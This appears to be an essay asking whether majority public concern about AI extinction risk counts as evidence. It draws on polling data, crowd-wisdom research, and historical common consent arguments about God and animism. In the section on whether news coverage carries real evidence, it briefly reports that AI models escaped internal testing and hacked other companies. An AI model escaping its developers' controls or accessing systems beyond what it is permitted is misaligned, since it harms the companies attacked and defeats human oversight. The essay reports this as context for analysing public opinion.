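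A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could show whether individuals changed their minds or whether different people call themselves liberals in 2026 than did in 2023. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports interviews with 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, of whom 1,241 had also taken part in February or March. Those interviews ended seven weeks before the resignation. If researchers put the same questions to this panel again, they could compare people who had seen the September posts with people who had not, although people who follow AI news probably differed from the others to begin with.

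### Experiments on warnings

Experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning who sees a warning. The largest set is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which covers three online experiments with 10,800 participants. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, the participants came from the United States and Britain. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms throughout.

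This is good evidence that warnings in the news can cause worry about catastrophe, but it doesn't show how much of the public's worry comes from them. People in an experiment answer soon after reading a headline, and the effect may wear off within days. But someone who reads news about AI every week for years gets much more exposure than any experiment provides. The fall in concern between 2023 and 2024 suggests that the effect of warnings fades unless something renews it.

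In April 2023, YouGov ran a smaller experiment in which it randomly assigned 1,000 people to one of three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders' letter and its fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. With about 333 people in each group, a gap of 4 points is well within sampling error. The order of questions also seems to have mattered little. YouGov's first poll that month mentioned the same fears before asking about the end of the human race and its second did not, but 46% were concerned in both.

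A sentence in a questionnaire probably had little effect because the letter had been in the news for two weeks and many respondents already knew about it. They may also have had settled opinions by then, but other results from the second poll make this doubtful. Before mentioning any particular threat, YouGov asked people whether they were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, and 43% said they were. When asked about nuclear weapons, 66% said they were concerned that these would end the human race. So at least 23% of respondents said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity but not about humanity ending. Naming a danger makes people more likely to worry about it, and a poll about AI names the same danger to every respondent.

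### Answers from before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the news soon covered AI constantly. If people had worried just as much before then, that coverage could not be the main source of their belief.

In 2016, YouGov began asking people in Britain to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that 5% picked robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. No other cause on the list became more popular in the 15 months after February 2022. YouGov connected the jump with ChatGPT and the newspaper headlines about extinction.

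This question is a demanding test, since a person could worry a lot about AI and still think nuclear war, climate change and pandemics more likely to wipe out humanity. But in the same surveys, the share of Britons who wanted the government to prepare realistic plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Almost half of that rise came before ChatGPT. Not all of these people had extinction in mind, but many were clearly uneasy about AI before the stories of 2023 appeared.

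The share of Britons who expected an event to wipe out humanity in their lifetime did not rise between 2022 and 2023, staying at about one in ten. But when asked what might cause extinction, more people named AI in 2023. This suggests that AI had become a more familiar answer, more than that people had learned the world was more dangerous than they had supposed.

### Films and first-hand experience

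Many specialists blame films for the unease about AI that existed before 2022. Most of the experts interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than from the real state of the technology. These are informed opinions rather than measurements. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, suggests that treating AI as humanlike may make imagined machine minds more vivid, but says that researchers still need to establish whether it does.

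Comparing age groups gives a rough check on the influence of films. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of American adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with only 30% of those aged 65 and over. If films were the main source of fear, older people should be at least as worried as younger ones, because they have had decades to watch murderous computers, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968 to *The Terminator* in 1984 and later films. Younger people may watch more science fiction or be more affected by recent films, so the poll doesn't rule out an influence from films.

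A better explanation may be that young people are more pessimistic about the future in general. In a YouGov poll, 62% of adults under 30 and 29% of those aged 65 and over were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, almost the same as the figures for AI. If much of the worry about AI comes from general pessimism, that worry would exist whether or not AI was dangerous.

First-hand experience would be a more valuable source, because millions of people can try AI themselves without relying on journalists. The same poll found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. General anxiety doesn't fully explain this, since the two groups worried equally about nuclear weapons. In the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs reported, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were also more concerned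 than average (49% compared with 36%).

But frequent users are probably younger and read more about AI, and either could account for the difference. In an early 2026 YouGov poll, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, only slightly more than the 41% of everyone else. Everyday use is also a poor test of what later systems could do.

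### Whether coverage carries real evidence

News coverage may still be how people learn about real developments, and opinion may change because the facts have changed. In July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked other companies. Anyone who had thought that AI systems would always stay where their developers put them had good reason to reconsider. People who became more worried that summer may have been responding sensibly.

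Coxon was also probably sincere, because he appears to have given up a great deal of money to issue his warning. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from making its technology sound powerful. Many members of the public also thought such warnings were sincere. In Public First's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human deaths believed what they said, and 26% thought that they were marketing their products.

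Hubinger's estimate was not new. Axios notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Musk had given figures as high as 20%. In September, millions of people learned what specialists had been telling one another for years. The estimates were evidence for people who had never heard them, but they gave specialists little new information.

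We can distinguish the two accounts by looking at how opinion changes when coverage and the facts point in different directions. If the public follows the facts, its concern should fall after a reassuring development, for example if researchers found a reliable way to control AI systems or showed that an alarming incident was a mistake. Nothing that reassuring has happened yet, so this has not been tested. Concern did fall after 2023, but AI kept improving and the most prominent people worried about it did not change their minds. The only reassuring fact one could point to is that two years passed without a disaster, so fading attention seems to explain the fall better.

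Another test is how people respond to dramatic events that get little coverage and to old facts that suddenly become famous. If the public follows the facts, people should respond to the events once they hear of them, but hardly at all to the old facts if they already knew them. Researchers could also show people strong and weak evidence of danger under equally frightening headlines. If people reacted more to the strong evidence, that would show some ability to judge it. Hoes and Gilardi compared kinds of headline, which doesn't test this ability.

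The existing evidence suggests that concern about AI follows media attention more than facts, mainly because concern was no higher in April 2026 than three years earlier and only liberals seem to have changed their views since 2023. Even if coverage did follow the facts, it would still be a shared source of people's beliefs.

### How many separate sources

The YouGov series gives a rough estimate of how much people's answers depend on one another. If the right answer about AI stayed the same from April 2023 to April 2026, and being concerned counts as a vote that AI is dangerous, then people become right or wrong together whenever national concern rises or falls. With the two April 2023 polls counted as one, the share who were concerned had a standard deviation of about 4 points. After an allowance for sampling error, this implies a correlation of about 0.006 between any two respondents,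 which limits the effective number of voters to about 170.

Liberals moved much further, from 42% to 61%. That change implies a correlation of roughly 0.03 to 0.07 among them, and an effective number of only about 15 to 30. These figures rest on just two polls, so they show only the rough scale. The effective number is also likely to be too high, because the calculation detects only influences that changed during those years. If everyone had already absorbed the same film or the same simple argument by 2023, it would have affected every poll equally, and the calculation would have missed it.

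Counting the sources directly gives a smaller number. Many of the best-known warnings come from a small group of researchers and executives who have worked at the same few companies and know one another's arguments. Much of the news about escaped models came from announcements by two of those companies, so it is only partly independent of those warnings. People's own experience with AI and their reasoning about what more capable beings might do add some evidence, though millions may have reasoned in the same way. General pessimism and loyalty to a political side add none, because they would produce the same answers if AI were safe.

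A reasonable estimate, based on judgement rather than measurement, is that the majority represents between 2 and 15 separate sources, most plausibly about 5. The figure would be near the top of that range if ordinary users learn a lot about the danger from their own experience, and near the bottom if nearly everybody is repeating the same researchers.

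## Averaged estimates and the wisdom of crowds

A vote discards much of what people think. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 11% and someone who puts it at 90% would both vote yes when asked whether it is at least one in ten. If pollsters ask for percentages instead, they can average them, and one useful result about averages does not assume that respondents are competent or independent.

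### Galton's ox

Late in 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to compete for prizes by guessing what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards and found 787 usable. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reported the middle guess as 1,207 pounds and the true weight as 1,198, an error of less than 1%.

Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found that he had miscopied both figures. The middle guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. Galton published the mean guess, which equalled the ox's weight, only after a reader of the journal raised the matter.

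Galton preferred the median, or middle guess, on democratic grounds, because a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. Most competitors would have voted that the ox weighed more than 1,150 pounds but not more than 1,250, because the median guess lay between those figures. Likewise, a majority accepts that the chance of extinction from AI is at least 10% only if the median estimate is at least 10%.

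Galton thought the average competitor was about as fit to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that most of the competitors were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and estimated weights for a living. He added that many of them entered such contests often, compared notes and corrected their next guesses. Galton answered that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were wild, but he admitted he had no facts to settle the matter. He suggested that future cards should ask for the competitor's occupation.

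### Page's identity

The social scientist Scott Page popularised a formula that explains why averages do well. It was already familiar to statisticians:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread

The crowd's error is the distance from its mean guess to the truth. The spread is the variance of the guesses, which is their average squared distance from that mean.

Each person's error is the difference between her guess and the crowd's mean plus the difference between that mean and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each difference plus twice their product. The products cancel when averaged over everyone, because the guesses above the mean exactly balance those below it. The average individual squared error therefore equals the spread plus the crowd's squared error, and rearranging gives the formula.

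Suppose that three people guess the weight of an ox that weighs 1,200 pounds. Their mean guess is 1,220.

| Guess | Error | Squared error | Distance from the mean guess | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,170 | −30 | 900 | −50 | 2,500 |
| 1,230 | +30 | 900 | +10 | 100 |
| 1,260 | +60 | 3,600 | +40 | 1,600 |
| Average | | 1,800 | | 1,400 |

The crowd's estimate is off by 20 pounds, so its squared error is 400, which is the members' average squared error of 1,800 minus the spread of 1,400. Because the spread is never negative, the crowd's squared error cannot exceed the average of its members' squared errors. This holds even if the members are ignorant or copy one another, so the identity is much more secure than the jury theorem.

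But the guarantee is also much weaker. Suppose all three people read the same misleading article about cattle and each guess 100 pounds more than before. The spread is still 1,400, so the crowd's squared error, 14,400, is still lower than its average member's, 15,800. But the crowd is now 120 pounds off, and the first person, who is only 70 pounds off, is a better guide. Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If a frightening film or a reassuring slogan has shifted everyone's estimate of the danger from AI in the same direction, the average shifts too.

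### Seeing other people's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied how a crowd's estimates change when its members learn what the others think. They had 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answer six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accurate estimates. Between estimates, they saw the group's mean for two of the questions, every member's estimate for another two, and no information about the group's estimates for the remaining two.

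When students could see what others thought, their answers converged, but the groups' collective error hardly changed. The truth also ended up further from the middle of the group's estimates, so an observer had to include about one more person's estimate on each side to bracket it. The students still became more confident. Anyone consulting one of these twelve-person groups might therefore easily trust it more after the students had seen what others thought than before.

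Page's identity implies that if the spread of estimates shrinks while the crowd's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker 2018) makes this point and notes that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed it. The students' individual estimates improved as they learned from one another, even though the average of those estimates did not.

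Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar. Some worked alone. The others were in networks of 40 and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to before revising their own answers twice. In networks where everybody had the same number of connections, the spread of answers fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but the error of the group's mean also fell, by 10%. The average individual's error fell by 23%, compared with 3% for people working alone. The groups improved because people with accurate answers changed them less, which moved the average towards those answers.

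In other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else, and the group followed that person. The error of the group's mean estimate fell by 43% when the central person's first answer pulled the mean towards the truth, and rose by 19% when that answer pulled the mean away. Even the gain in the equal networks may not be reliable, since Becker did not find it again in a later experiment on financial forecasts.

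*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to explain why such results conflict. Giving a few people more influence tended to improve the group's estimate when some very large initial estimates pulled up the mean, and to worsen it when the initial estimates were more symmetrical.

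The public debate about AI resembles the network with a central person. A respondent whom a pollster asked for a number in the week after Evan Hubinger's warning may well have repeated his figure of 10%. A cluster of answers near 10% would then mainly show how widely his estimate had spread.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of one speaker. At Harvard in March, Nate Soares presented the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. Nine of the 15 who had known little about the subject raised theirs and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. The share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17%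 to 28%. The newcomers may have learned something true or merely deferred to the speaker. Their estimates can't be checked against a known answer, as the murder estimates in the Zurich study could.

### The surprisingly popular answer

If most people share a misconception, neither a vote nor an average will correct it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a method that sometimes can:

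1. Ask each person for an answer.
2. Ask each person what percentage of the others will give each answer.
3. Average these predictions.
4. Choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who know this expect most people to get it wrong.

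Suppose, for example, that 60% of people say yes, but that 90% would have said yes if Philadelphia were the capital. People know both rates and start out thinking the two answers equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, someone who leans towards yes should think it 60% likely that Philadelphia is the capital, and so predict that 78% will say yes. Someone who leans towards no should think it 20% likely and predict 66%. The average prediction is about 73%. Only 60% say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the method chooses it. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes against an average prediction of about 77%, and the method would choose "yes".

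An ordinary poll doesn't measure how many people would say yes if AI were safe. This method is meant to get that baseline from the respondents themselves, and it can move the cutoff away from one half. When Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals whether paintings were worth more than $30,000, the professionals leaned towards no because they knew that most paintings are cheap. For a $100,000 painting, a typical professional was right 30% of the time and the majority only 10%. The method in effect lowered the share of yes votes needed to call a painting expensive from 50% to about 25%.

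Across 490 questions, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

To use the method on AI, a pollster would have to ask two questions. The first might be "Given current evidence, is the chance that AI causes human extinction at least one in ten?" The phrase "given current evidence" follows a suggestion by Prelec and colleagues, who point out that the method can find only the answer that best fits the respondents' evidence, which may be misleading. The second question would be "What percentage of other people will say yes?" Suppose that 60 out of 100 people say yes to the first question. If they predict 80% on average and the other 40 predict 65%, the overall prediction is 74%. Yes is then less popular than predicted, so the method selects no. If the two groups instead predict 60% and 35%, the overall prediction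 is 50%, and the method selects yes.

However, the method is unlikely to work here. People have some idea how others would answer if Philadelphia were the capital, because they know how people answer questions about real capitals. They have much less idea how the public would talk about AI if it were safe. Many would base their predictions on published polls, so the method would compare one poll with people's memory of another. It can also favour fringe beliefs. If 6% of people believed that the moon landings were faked and everyone predicted 3%, the method would select that answer as correct.

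No pollster appears to have put both questions to the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the nearest equivalent, a 2022 tournament. Specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated various risks to humanity and predicted one another's estimates. Those who predicted the others best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This favours the lower estimates if people who understand other forecasters also tend to understand the risks. But people may also predict a group well simply because their own opinions are typical of it.

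### What the public estimates

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median of around 15% among Americans for the same outcome and date, though the most common answer was about 1%. At least half of the Rethink Priorities respondents therefore accepted the one-in-ten claim, but most of the college graduates did not, so Premise 1 of the argument from majority belief holds only in the Rethink Priorities survey.

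Education may account for some of the difference, but the form of the question can matter far more. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance".

| Respondents | How they answered | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 |
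|---|---|---|
| US respondents | Likelihood as a percentage | About 15% |
| 912 college graduates | Percentage | 2% |
| People from the same sample of graduates | "1 in X", after ten examples | 1 in 30 million |

The last estimate is 600,000 times lower than the one above it. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute told readers of the announcement, in a reply, that the size of the effect had surprised everyone there and that researchers have done very little work on forecasts of low probabilities.

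One reader suggested that people mostly see odds used for rare events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for events such as elections, where the figure is usually between 5% and 95%. If so, people who think extinction very unlikely may write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds, and mean much the same by both. The examples may also have lowered the answers, since most people had probably never thought of a number of their own. Showing the same examples as percentages would help separate the two explanations.

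The graduates' other forecasts do not fit well with their answers in either format. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. Their median estimate of the year in which humanity would die out was 2500. If the danger were constant from year to year, an even chance of extinction by 2500 would imply about an 11% chance by 2100.

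The graduates' median for AI was two fifths of their median for all causes in one format and half of it in the other. They seem to have had a fairly stable view that AI makes up a large part of the danger, but hardly any view of how large the danger is. Their estimates may be of some use for ranking threats. But because a change of format can move the answer by a factor of 600,000, the estimates are almost no help in judging whether the chance is 1% or 10%.

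Multiple-choice answers create a different problem. The lowest option at the Harvard event was "under 5%", and Kestin and Soares counted everyone who chose it as 2.5% when they calculated the mean. A person who thought the chance was one in a million would have been counted at 25,000 times her actual estimate. The question also covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and assumed that AI companies would face little interference, so the audience's median of 40–60% before the talk is not comparable with the figures in the table. The audience was also not representative of the public, because its members had chosen to spend an evening on this subject.

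### Mean and median

The choice between the mean and the median made little difference to Galton's result for the ox, but it can decide the answer when people estimate the probability of extinction. Suppose nine people give estimates of 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%. The median is 2%, but the mean is nearly 19%, because the three highest estimates make up about 95% of the total. Lowering the smallest estimate from one in 100,000 to one in a billion would not noticeably change either figure. This group thinks AI is dangerous in the one-in-ten sense if we use the mean, but not if we use the median.

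The Zurich students' first estimates were skewed in the same way:

| Question | True value | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 130 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 170 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 4,000 |

The mean was closer to the truth than an individual student's estimate only 21% of the time. This is consistent with Page's identity, because a few huge guesses raised the students' average squared error above the squared error of the mean. A crowd can therefore be "better than the average member" in squared error and still be further from the truth than most of its members.

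Errors also fail to cancel when the right answer is close to zero, since nobody can give a probability below zero to balance those who go too high. Suppose the right answer is one in a million and 95% of people give it, while the other 5% answer at random between 0% and 100%. The mean will be about 2.5%, or 25,000 times too high, even though the respondents share no bias towards alarm. The median will be exactly right. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a survey report, warns that a mean and standard deviation are very unlikely to describe such estimates well.

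However, there is a good argument for the mean. A reader who thinks each of the nine people is equally likely to have the right probability should adopt their mean of 19%, because the one-in-nine chance that the right figure is 90% contributes 10 points by itself. The median would ignore how high the top estimates were. But this argument assumes that the person who said 90% meant it and is as likely to be right as anyone else. It is more persuasive for a panel of people who have studied the question than for a poll in which some respondents pick numbers carelessly.

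Researchers can test which kind of average works best on questions with known answers. The median did much better than the mean in Zurich, although it was still too low on all six questions. Nobody can make this comparison for extinction, so choosing between 2% and 19% requires a judgement about the people who gave the estimates.

### Questions that nobody can check

Most of the evidence for the wisdom of crowds comes from questions whose answers somebody could check, like those about the ox, the sweets and the state capitals. Some were forecasts. Becker cites a 1944 survey that asked American soldiers when an armistice would end the Second World War, and the mean was more accurate than 85% of the individual answers. But the soldiers knew that all wars end, and they could base their estimates on news from the front.

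Researchers also tend to choose questions that suit crowds. Lorenz and colleagues chose questions whose exact answers the students would not know, but left out any on which they would have no idea at all. A question about the chance of extinction from AI might well have failed that test, at least for most of the public. And if Perry-Coste was right about the butchers and farmers of Plymouth, the most famous success of a crowd came from people with years of feedback on their guesses.

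The 2022 tournament may eventually provide a partial check on extinction estimates. Its participants also made forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to measure whether people who are accurate over short periods are also accurate over long ones. If they are, a reader could give more weight to the extinction estimates of participants with good records. Pollsters who ask the public about extinction seldom also ask them for forecasts that can be checked within a few years, so the public's estimates can rarely be weighted this way.

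## Common consent arguments in other disputes

Philosophers have argued from majority belief for more than two thousand years, mostly about questions that, like human extinction, have no track record of answers that were later checked. Most of this work is about the existence of God, so the most careful versions of the argument and objections to it come from that debate.

### From Cicero to Mill

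In Plato's *Laws*, a character named Clinias argues that the gods must exist because Greeks and foreigners alike believe in them. Cicero gave the argument its best-known form in his dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods* (45 BC). One of his speakers says that people everywhere believe in gods, whatever their education, customs or laws. He concludes that the belief must be innate, and that any belief innate in everyone must be true. As Marcus William Hunt explains in *Common Consent Arguments for Belief in God* (2022), the speaker is comparing the explanation that the belief is innate with the explanation that it comes from education and custom. Education and custom vary between countries and change over time, so they seem a poor explanation of a belief that does not. Another speaker adds that belief in the gods has grown stronger over time. Meierding, in *The Consensus Gentium Argument* (1998),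 thinks this growth was what Cicero found so compelling.

John Locke attacked the argument in 1689. According to Edwards's encyclopedia article *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God* (1967), Locke denied that belief in God was universal, citing ancient atheists and travellers' reports of whole nations with no notion of God. He also denied that a universal idea has to be innate, since everyone has an idea of the sun only because everyone has seen it. This second objection undermines the claim about innateness but does little to weaken the inference from agreement to truth, since the sun does exist.

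Some defenders explained the exceptions away. The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi dismissed atheists as freaks of nature. When deaf-blind people reported that they had no idea of God until somebody taught them, the nineteenth-century theologian Charles Hodge answered that they had known of God all along, but so faintly that the knowledge seemed like nothing. Edwards objects that if no possible answer counts as unbelief, the premise is no longer a fact about what people believe.

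David Hume offered a rival explanation of religious belief in *The Natural History of Religion* (1757). He thought the earliest religions had many gods, and that people came to believe in them out of hope and fear about things they could not control, such as illness and the weather. If he was right, belief in a single God became the majority view late, and hope and fear would have led people to believe in gods whether or not any existed.

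John Stuart Mill drew the general lesson in an essay on theism published in 1874, after his death. He granted that an opinion is presumptively true when many people hold it, but said an opponent can rebut the presumption by pointing to "some other real or possible cause for its prevalence". The likelihood ratio shows why this works. If people would almost certainly believe in God if God existed, and would have a one in five chance of believing if God did not exist, the ratio is about 5. If we then learn that fear alone would have produced the belief four times in five, the ratio falls to 1.25, although nobody has shown that God does not exist.

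Mill also thought it circular to argue that an innate belief must be true. The only reason he could find for trusting such a belief was that an honest God had made the human mind, but God's existence was what the argument was supposed to prove. In 1967, Edwards reported that hardly any professional philosophers thought the argument had any logical force, though popular religious writers still used it.

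### The framed butler

Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, reopened the subject by examining the smaller claim that widespread belief in God is significant evidence that God exists, though other evidence, such as the existence of evil, might outweigh it. We often treat other people's beliefs as evidence. If a woman thinks the recycling lorry comes tomorrow but sees that all her neighbours have put their bins out today, she should change her mind.

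Kelly then describes a case in which a man who hates his butler frames him for a crime so well that the police and the public all conclude the butler is guilty. Their belief is reasonable, because the evidence they have points to him. But the man who planted it learns nothing from their agreement. He knows they would have blamed the butler whether or not he was guilty, so for him the likelihood ratio is 1. A stranger who hears only that everyone thinks the butler is guilty should still count this as evidence, because people don't usually agree without good reason. The same majority belief can therefore be strong evidence for one person and no evidence for another, depending on what each knows about its origin.

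Kelly's general rule is that agreement on a belief supports it only if its truth is part of the best explanation of the agreement. If ten people separately work through a hard calculation and all get 138, the best explanation is that the answer is 138. If nine of them copied from the tenth, the copying explains the agreement, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than the tenth person's answer alone.

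Kelly considers this the best objection to the argument about God, because believers have mostly influenced one another or drawn on common sources. He points out that nobody thinks the case for Islam would be stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. But he doesn't think religious belief is quite like copying in an exam, because some isolated peoples came to it separately, and believers have a lifetime to abandon what their parents taught them. How much their continued belief counts as evidence depends on how critically they examine their religion, and Kelly leaves the strength of the argument open.

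Kelly also disagrees with Cicero about innateness. If everybody in one world were born believing in God and everybody in another came to believe through experience, he thinks the agreement in the second world would probably be better evidence. In the first, natural selection might have favoured the belief for reasons unrelated to its truth.

### Later defences of the argument about God

*Should We Grant Epistemic Trust to Others?*, a short critical essay, sets out Linda Zagzebski's argument from self-trust. A person has to trust her own faculties because she could check them only by using them. Other people's faculties are like hers, and she should treat like cases alike, so she owes their faculties the same general trust. Another person's belief is therefore some reason to share it, and the belief of millions is a stronger reason, especially if they reached it separately. Zagzebski holds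 that, even after allowing for believers who influenced one another, many millions reached their belief independently.

The essay objects that a person can trust only those she has observed trying to find the truth, which would reduce the millions to a handful. This seems too strict, since we sensibly believe strangers who tell us the time. Marcus William Hunt raises the more serious difficulty that many people receive their religion, or lack of one, passively in childhood and never examine it. Trusting someone's faculties gives us reason to share her belief only if she used them to form or keep it.

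Meierding quantifies the argument. The natural causes of belief in God would probably operate whether or not God existed, but if God did exist, he might also reveal himself, so majority belief is more likely if God exists. Meierding suggests a probability of 0.3 if God exists and 0.1 if he does not. This likelihood ratio of 3 raises an even chance that God exists to 75%.

The result depends heavily on the 0.1. Meierding defends it against theories that religion spreads because it holds societies together. He argues that animals cooperate without religion, and that using these theories to predict religion's popularity is circular because scholars devised them already knowing how common it is. But an explanation devised after the fact may still be correct. If it raised the 0.1 to 0.25, the ratio would fall to 1.2, and an even chance would rise only to about 55%. Meierding's approach also creates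 a problem for believers, because if a God who wants people to know him makes belief more likely, then everyone who sincerely looks for him and does not find him is evidence against his existence.

Matheson's *The Common Consent Argument* connects the argument with research on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well people, including oneself, have judged the direct evidence. If a sensible friend has looked into local landscaping companies and prefers one, her preference suggests that she has good evidence, even to someone who hasn't seen it. Matheson also cites Condorcet's theorem and notes that billions of people believe in God. With that many voters, each 51% likely to be right, the theorem would make God's existence practically certain. This result is no more credible than the theorem's results for polls about AI.

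Matheson acknowledges that both of the theorem's premises, competence and independence, are doubtful here. We can't measure people's competence about God without first assuming that God does or does not exist, so he suggests looking at how well they do on related religious questions. By Marcus William Hunt's figures, about 31% of the world's people are Christians and 25% are Muslims, so whichever religion is true, if any is, most people don't follow it. Independence is doubtful because where and when people are born greatly influences what they believe about God, and rulers have often used their power to spread a religion.

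The most confident recent defence is *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism* (Braddock, 2023). Braddock estimates that about 90% of people believe in what anthropologists call a High God, a supreme being who created or governs everything. He considers the objection that experts disagree with this majority, and replies that although most philosophers are atheists, more than 70% of those who specialise in the philosophy of religion believe in God. However, believers may be more likely than atheists to choose that speciality, so the figure may partly reflect who enters the field.

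Braddock gives two answers to the independence objection. First, he argues that many adults have assessed their belief for themselves. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, the most common reason for believing in God was the design, beauty or complexity of the world (28.6%), while only 7.2% said they had been raised to believe. But people often don't know why they believe something, and copying one's parents is not a flattering reason to give. Second, he argues that people do not depend on a few original prophets, because psychologists have found that children in many cultures naturally see the world as the work of a powerful designer. This finding is evidence against copying, but a tendency that all humans share is itself a common cause, and if it is misleading, it misleads everybody. Such a tendency also makes the real world more like the one in which people are born believing, where Kelly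 thought agreement was weaker evidence.

### Nature spirits and isolated communities

Tiddy Smith's argument for animism relies on agreement among isolated communities, which cannot copy one another. He first made it in 2020 and restates it in *How to Fail to Debunk Animism* (2022). Smith argues that nearly everyone in nearly every isolated community has independently believed that some rocks, rivers, mountains and trees have spirits that can affect the world. He holds that what such communities agree on is probably true, so these spirits probably exist. Smith thinks the corresponding argument for God fails because isolated peoples agree much less about a creator. He says belief in one God spread around the world through conquest, disease, economic pressure and missionaries, which are no evidence that it is true.

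Hendricks (2021), in *How to Debunk Animism*, accepts all of this for the sake of argument but adds that hardly anyone now believes in nature spirits. If spirits made themselves known to people 500 years ago, they should also do so today, especially since modern societies are destroying the places they live in. Their silence is much easier to explain if they don't exist. Hendricks says that if the agreement of isolated peoples makes nature spirits three times more likely, the present lack of belief makes them at least three times less likely, and the two facts cancel out.

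Smith replies that today's unbelief is not evidence against spirits, because of how it spread. Colonial powers suppressed traditional religions, and many Māori in New Zealand became Christians because they thought that European medicine drew its power from the cross. He also suggests that the spirits may have broken off relations with people who attack them, or that city dwellers may have forgotten how to listen to them. The first reply applies Mill's test well, but the other two seem no more than possible, and Hendricks had asked for likely explanations.

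Smith's last reply weakens his own case. He points out that young children everywhere treat lifeless things as if they had minds, so most of the world's children under 12 are in effect animists. If so, isolated communities may agree about spirits simply because their members all had this habit as children. It may have evolved because mistaking a stick for a snake was safer than mistaking a snake for a stick. Smith and Braddock both cite the psychologist Deborah Kelemen's work on how children explain nature, Smith to support belief in nature spirits and Braddock to support belief in a High God.

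*Invisible Intelligent Power* (2021), a philosophical blog post, argues that both sides misdescribe the tradition, because its defenders did not simply infer that a belief is probably true from the fact that nearly everyone holds it. Edwards agrees that philosophers have rarely made the argument in such a simple form. Cicero's speaker, for example, also needed the claim that nature does not deceive us.

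### Witnesses who never met

Ahmed (2015), in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses*, explains why isolation is not enough. Hume had argued that when someone reports a miracle, it is always more likely that she is lying or mistaken than that the miracle happened. In 1837, the mathematician Charles Babbage replied that enough independent witnesses could overcome any improbability if each told the truth more often than not. For instance, if each witness is right 60% of the time, 69 who agree make a one-in-a-trillion event more likely than not.

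Danaher (2018), in *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection*, describes the example Ahmed uses to answer Babbage. Hundreds of sealed cells face a stage, and each holds an honest and sensible witness who has never had contact with the others. A self-proclaimed prophet has announced a miracle. Each witness writes down what she sees and leaves, and every report says that a man walked across a tank of water.

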